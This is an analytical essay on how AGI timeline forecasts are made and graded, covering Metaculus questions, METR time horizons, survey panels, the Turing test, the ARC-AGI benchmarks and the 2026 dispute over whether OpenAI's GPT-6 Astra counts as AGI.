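Metaculus has two long-running questions that define general AI as passing several tests. The easier one, on "weakly general" AI, includes the SAT and video games, and its forecast date swung after GPT-3. The harder one includes expert-level questions on any subject, programming interviews and assembling a Lego set. Both also require the system to explain its choices and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person.

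Alexander found that the dates for the two questions had moved more or less together. A forecaster who built up the dates from the individual tests would sometimes move one without the other, so users seem to have been reacting to AI progress in general. Most commenters thought the easier question's date fell in spring 2022 because of Google's paper on PaLM, a language model that worked much like GPT-3 but was trained with far more computing power. One user wrote that earlier papers had proposed a scaling law, a rule for how ability grows with computing power, and that PaLM had confirmed it still held. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly moved the date.

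Unlike Metaculus users, the AI Impacts respondents made their large shift after ChatGPT rather than after PaLM. Metaculus users had the better reason for their timing, because PaLM was evidence about a cause of progress that could affect many tasks, including ones AI had not yet done. ChatGPT met five survey milestones, but it gave Metaculus users less new evidence because they had already accepted that models would keep improving.

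Ajeya Cotra has published reasons for one of her own revisions. In 2022 she moved her median for transformative AI from around 2052 to 2040. By Alexander's count, about one and a half of her four reasons amounted to finding the GPT models more impressive than she had expected. Another was a lower standard for what counted as transformative, and the rest corrected other inputs to her model, such as the price of computing. A reader who saw only the 12-year change might credit all of it to early milestones. (Cotra later came third in the AI Digest survey, so in her case at least, a willingness to revise general dates went with good short-term forecasts.)

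More recently, the median date on the easier Metaculus question has moved later, even though AI reached some milestones early. The median was in 2027 in August 2025 and in 2028 by July 2026. Over roughly the same period, AI's score on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94%, according to Todd's figures.

The median date could have slipped without users becoming disappointed with AI. If they think an event is equally likely to happen in any month until it does, each month that passes without it makes the median date a month later. Here the median was about two years ahead both times. The mathematics results could have brought the date closer but evidently had little effect. One likely reason is that the question requires passing every test in the bundle, so a better mathematics score doesn't help if the Turing test is what remains. The delay may also be partly practical, since somebody has to run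 the tests and satisfy the question's detailed rules.

### From a measured pace to a date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, links narrow progress to general AI through AI research. In Epoch AI's summary of this view, AI systems automate AI research and development, which leads to a surge in what AI can do. The forecast date depends on how fast the relevant abilities are improving, how good they must be for AI to take over the research, and how much the research would then speed up.

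The usual measure of pace comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It times skilled people on software tasks and finds the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate, which it calls the model's time horizon. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the time needed to reach some target is

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

In April 2026, the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The doubling times below are illustrations, not the project's estimates.

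| Target horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | early 2027 | autumn 2027 |
| One working month (167 hours) | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | autumn 2029 | spring 2032 |

The dates change again if AI speeds up its own development. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in early 2030 instead of spring 2032.

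In a calculation like this, doubling twice as fast as expected halves the whole wait, as if the correlation between errors about pace and errors about the date were 1. Conversely, the slower-than-predicted progress that Lifland and Kokotajlo found when they graded *AI 2027* would lengthen the wait by about half if it continued. The method is useful because forecasters have to say exactly how a test result should change their date. But it assumes the link between narrow progress and general AI that anyone making the offset argument needs to establish, and a target such as "one working year" is a judgement that can't be checked in advance with test scores.

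Even people who accept the trend tend to forecast later dates than it implies. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks the time-horizon trend would reach human-level performance near the early end of that range. His median is several years later because progress might stall, models might be unable to keep learning on the job, or a shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow everything down. Automated research could also bring the date forward. He thinks the AI Futures Project has done some of the best work on that question, but says even its members have low confidence in the answer.

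The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel made nearer-term and longer-term forecasts of the same measure. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives each group's median forecast for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 and for the year when it will reach eight hours. The third column extends the growth each group expected between late April and December 2026.

| Group | End of 2026 | Eight hours, if that pace continues | Eight hours, the group's own date |
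|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | end of 2027 | 2037 |

All three groups expected the horizon to at least double in about eight months, then allowed much longer for the next, slightly larger step. The medians may come from different people, and some may have answered after METR added a new model during the survey, but these possibilities can't easily explain a gap of nearly ten years in the public's answers. The groups seem to have made the mistake Todd found in his own forecasts, which was to expect recent fast progress to fade. XPT participants might have avoided some of this error by extending the trend, since individual forecasters there failed to beat a simple rule that did so. That was partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

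The panel's dates for AGI are much later. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert put it at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. The definition requires AI to beat a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both groups' median dates therefore put AGI about 20 years after eight-hour software tasks.

If AI reaches the eight-hour mark at the end of 2027, it will be about two and a half years ahead of the median expert forecast of 2030. An expert who keeps the 20-year gap between that milestone and AGI fixed would then move AGI from 2050 to about 2048. An expert who shortens the wait for AGI by the same proportion as the wait for the milestone would move it to about 2036. As groups, the AI Impacts respondents behaved more like the second expert after ChatGPT's release, and Metaculus users in 2026 behaved more like the first.

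## How the AI effect changes what counts as a hit or a miss

Grading a forecast requires a standard of success, and people often revise their standards as machines improve. The best-known description of this habit is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", which Hofstadter printed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. On the *CV* page of his website, Tesler dates his remark to around 1970 and gives the wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

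The misquotation describes a change of label. Reading printed text and recognising speech were core AI problems until software did them well, and then people began to treat them as ordinary engineering. McCorduck called this an "odd paradox" in *Machines Who Think*, because other fields absorb AI's successes and leave its researchers with the unsolved problems. Relabelling does not affect the grade of any forecast, since the forecasters were predicting what machines would do.

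Tesler's own wording is more troublesome because if intelligence is whatever machines haven't done, no machine can ever have it, and every forecast of general AI must fail. The definition of HLMI avoids this problem because it mentions only tasks and costs.

Tesler thought the cause was pride. Many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, he argued, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested instead that people dismiss a system as "just computation" once they understand how it works.

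### An experiment on human uniqueness

In *The AI Effect*, Santoro and Monin (2023) tested an explanation close to Tesler's in five studies with 5,111 participants. They first sorted 20 human attributes into those people thought AI shared, such as using logic or language, and those people thought only humans had, such as personality and beliefs.

In the main experiment, as described by Stanford's business school, half of about 800 participants read an article about "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes, including morality and relationships. Other studies checked whether participants were treating AI as a person or guessing what the researchers wanted. In the last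 study, merely mentioning AI advances produced the effect.

The experiments make Tesler's motive more plausible, but they did not directly test how people grade forecasts. Participants rated what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. The main finding was that personality and morality gained importance, not that logic and language lost it. Participants also gave their ratings soon after the reading, and Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will get used to AI advances and stop revising their views.

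### Raising the bar or learning about the test

Someone who stops counting a task as a sign of intelligence may be protecting human pride, or may have discovered that the task needs less intelligence than it seemed to. These cases can look identical from outside, because in both the person said the task required intelligence until a machine did it.

*Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that conventional usage determines what "intelligent" means, as it does for other vague words such as "water". On that view, people who change how they use the word are not making a mistake. But a forecaster in 1967 used words as people did then, so a later change in usage cannot make the forecast wrong.

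Three questions help to tell the cases apart:

1. Did someone write down the criterion before a machine met it?
2. Did its authors say in advance what passing would show?
3. Does the machine that passed lack abilities that the authors wanted the test to represent?

Suppose researchers wrote that any machine that passed their test would be generally intelligent, and a machine then passes. If it plainly lacks general intelligence, the researchers have learned that their test was a poor proxy. Hofstadter was in this position with chess after Deep Blue won. But if critics add a new requirement when they cannot name anything important that the machine lacks, they are raising the bar.

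Test designers can also take the safer approach of saying beforehand that passing will not prove anything about general AI. If a system passes, they can then deny that general AI has arrived without changing their position. But success on such a test, however impressive, can never settle whether it has arrived.

### What a moved bar does to each record

| Change after the forecast | Effect on general-date forecasts | Effect on narrow milestone forecasts |
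|---|---|---|
| People raise the bar | An old forecast stays among the failures, and its waiting-time ratio keeps growing | A solved task stops counting as evidence that general AI is near |
| People lower the bar | Some failures become hits or near misses, and distant dates become pessimistic misses | A solved task counts as a large step towards general AI, or as its arrival |

In a hypothetical example, someone predicts in 2010 that machines will do most human professions as well as a typical person by 2030. Machines manage it in 2032, so the ratio is 1.1. But by then people have adopted the HLMI standard, which machines don't meet until 2050. A critic who grades the forecast by the newer standard gets a ratio of 2 and concludes that it was seriously wrong, although it was only two years off by its original standard.

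The grade of a narrow forecast is harder to change, because a machine still did the task in the year it did it. People instead revise how much the task matters. In the earlier example, one early milestone cut a 40-year wait for general AI to 22 years with a correlation of 0.6, but only to 36 with a correlation of 0.1. A reader who switches from the higher correlation to the lower one after the machine succeeds therefore cancels 14 years of that reduction. The switch may be right, but the reader needs a better reason for it than the success itself, because someone who lowers the correlation after every success will never let an early milestone change the date much.

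### The Turing test

Alan Turing wrote down his criterion in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years machines would do so well at this test that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a close version of Turing's test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Participants spoke for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, questioners picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. If this was the first system to meet Turing's criterion, the wait was 75 years instead of the 50 he predicted, a ratio of 1.5. An earlier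 system might have passed if someone had tested it properly, so 1.5 is an upper limit.

This adds a slightly optimistic miss to the record of old forecasts about narrow tasks. It is weak evidence about general AI, and people had good reasons to stop treating the test as a sign of it. Turing proposed the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, and he did not claim that a machine that won could do every job. The results also show that the test is a poor measure of ability. GPT-4o, which could write essays and computer programs, passed for human 21% of the time without the persona instructions. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turned people's statements back into questions, passed 23% of the time.

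In the same passage, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He expected people to describe machines this way more readily as the machines improved, the opposite of what Tesler observed twenty years later.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI tests are the best modern case for the three questions, because their makers have written so much about what the tests measure. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than how well it performs tasks it has practised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers are useless.

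*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020 and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, called this a genuine breakthrough.

ARC Prize also denied that o3 was AGI, and its denial holds up well on the three questions. It said it had repeated "dozens of times" that year that the test was not an acid test for AGI. It could name things o3 lacked, since even with the extra computing power the model failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find very easy. It had also been working on a harder version since 2022, long before o3 passed the first.

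ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required longer chains of reasoning, and people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The best entry in that year's competition, which limited computing power, scored 24%. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that by July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring over 90% on both versions.

The foundation later found a reason to trust these scores less. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received grids of plain numbers and, in its reasoning, correctly named the colour that ARC puzzles assign to each number, although nobody had told it the colours or mentioned ARC. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model. It believes that developers, deliberately or not, had trained leading models on so many similar puzzles that the models could solve new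 ones with less adaptation. If so, the scores overstated the ability Chollet wanted to measure, and the foundation was right to look for another test.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, has 135 simple games with no instructions. The player has to explore, discover the rules, guess the goal and carry out a plan. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public could finish it on their first attempt. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means some people solved each game, not that a typical person solved them all.

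The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline on a level scores 1% for it, and one that takes twice as many scores 25%. A cap limits the reward for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more. A total score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that the model finished 60% of the games.

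Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and determines what it retains between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for all companies and carries forward only the notes the model writes. OpenAI's settings preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and compress older material when the record grows too long.

| When, in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | OpenAI's settings |
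|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI itself ran the test that produced the 38.3% score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize ran both tests of Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI launched in September, and reported them in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With OpenAI's settings and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, well above its best result on the standard harness.

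The fair comparison is on the standard harness, where OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% and its older model scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the older model's 7.8%. Even the smaller gain is very large for two months.

Few people close to the test expected this result. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that he believed only a system built on a completely new paradigm would master the games. He doubted that a big laboratory could do it with money and computing power. He gave no date, so his forecast has no waiting-time ratio, but like other recent forecasts about tests, it was too cautious. Alberto made a better forecast in July, when he extended the line on the chart and got a date before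 the end of the year.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

The foundation's paper defines beating the test as matching or exceeding human efficiency on private games the AI has never seen. With OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize accepts that Astra has surpassed human parity on this measure, at least on the 55 private games it uses for commercial models.

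It is less clear whether those settings satisfy the original rules. The paper ruled out a harness for official scores but allowed anything a company builds into a general-purpose service, as long as it wasn't designed for the test. Chollet accepted such general settings in July, before Astra existed. The 99.9% is therefore a legitimate result under a rule ARC Prize had already adopted. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, which Astra has not done.

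On what passing would show, the foundation has been less consistent.

| Where | Position |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's page for the 2025 preview | People can declare AGI when a system matches "the learning efficiency of humans" |
| Donkers, spring 2026 | Mastering the test would not mean AGI, but failing it means no AGI |
| The foundation's paper, 2026 | The gap between AI and AGI is "definitionally a moving target" |
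| ARC Prize, September 2026 | Astra is meaningful progress, but ARC Prize does not claim it is AGI |

ARC Prize's preview page, *ARC-AGI-3*, is consistent with the later refusal if human learning efficiency means efficiency at every skill, not just at these games. Readers could easily have missed that distinction. When the foundation released its data on human players in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote that AGI did not yet exist and called the data "the receipt". Astra now outperforms the people in that data.

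To explain what Astra still lacks, ARC Prize points to the limits of the test. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complicated and open-ended. This is a sound reason not to infer general intelligence from the score, but it is weaker evidence than ARC Prize had against o3 in 2024, when it could publish easy puzzles that o3 had failed. Its account of Astra does not name any task that ordinary people find easy and Astra cannot do with OpenAI's settings.

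Before the launch, the makers expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games it could solve. They found instead that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

ARC Prize has not clearly raised the bar with its verdict on Astra, but its next test may show whether it is doing so. In 2024 Chollet said people would know AGI had arrived when nobody could invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. If the foundation builds another test of that kind and leading models fail it, Chollet's criterion will still be unmet. But the foundation says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds better versions of itself. Ordinary people cannot do the second of these. An AI that failed such a test might still meet the 2024 criterion, and anyone who then used the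 failure to deny that AGI had arrived would be raising the bar.

### The dispute over AGI in 2026

Before Astra came out, people were already claiming that AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said so in the spring, as did the physicist who coined the term, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. When Astra came out, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on the 99.9%, TNW reports. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed that a first stage of AGI had arrived.

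Knoop, however, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". TNW also cites results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Astra scored the same as the model it replaced on the firm's broad index at the time. It was better at long pieces of office work and made up fewer facts, but it was worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. A system that had become generally intelligent would presumably have improved more evenly.

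Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions.

| Standard | What it requires | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester's "competent" AGI | Effective work in one domain, under close supervision, on tasks that take days | Met, according to Forrester |
| ARC Prize's AGI | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Met on one set of games, with OpenAI's settings |
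| OpenAI's AGI, 2018 | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not something a score on games can show |
| HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Not met |

Forrester wrote its definition in advance, along with a forecast that this stage would arrive between 2026 and 2030, and that forecast counts as a hit on its own terms. But a system that needs close supervision in a specific domain is far short of what Good or Minsky had in mind, so the hit is not evidence about their forecasts. OpenAI's case is harder to make because its written definition concerns work, and a puzzle score is at most indirect evidence of a system's ability to do work.

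The choice of definition greatly affects the general record. If graders accepted September 2026 as the arrival date, forecasts could for the first time prove too late, as well as too early.

| Forecast | Forecast wait | Wait if AGI arrived in September 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | 16 years | 64 years | 4 |
| Vinge, 1993 | 30 years | 33 years | 1.1 |
| AI Impacts median, 2016 | 45 years | 10 years | 0.2 |
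| AI Impacts median, December 2024 | 18 years | under 2 years | 0.1 |

If the survey respondents were graded by OpenAI's announcement, the general record would contain large pessimistic misses, and narrow milestones would not be needed to offset the old failures. But the respondents were estimating when HLMI would arrive, which includes folding laundry and wiring houses, and Astra's success at grid games does not show that machines can do either. Grading them by the announcement would hold their forecasts to a lower standard than the one they were asked about, which is the same kind of mistake as grading an old forecast by a newer and higher standard. The Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI avoids both mistakes, because its users agreed on a list of tests in advance and an announcement cannot settle it.

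Roose predicted that a company would claim in 2026 or 2027 to have created AGI. That prediction depends only on whether a company makes the claim, so he was right if TNW describes OpenAI's launch correctly.
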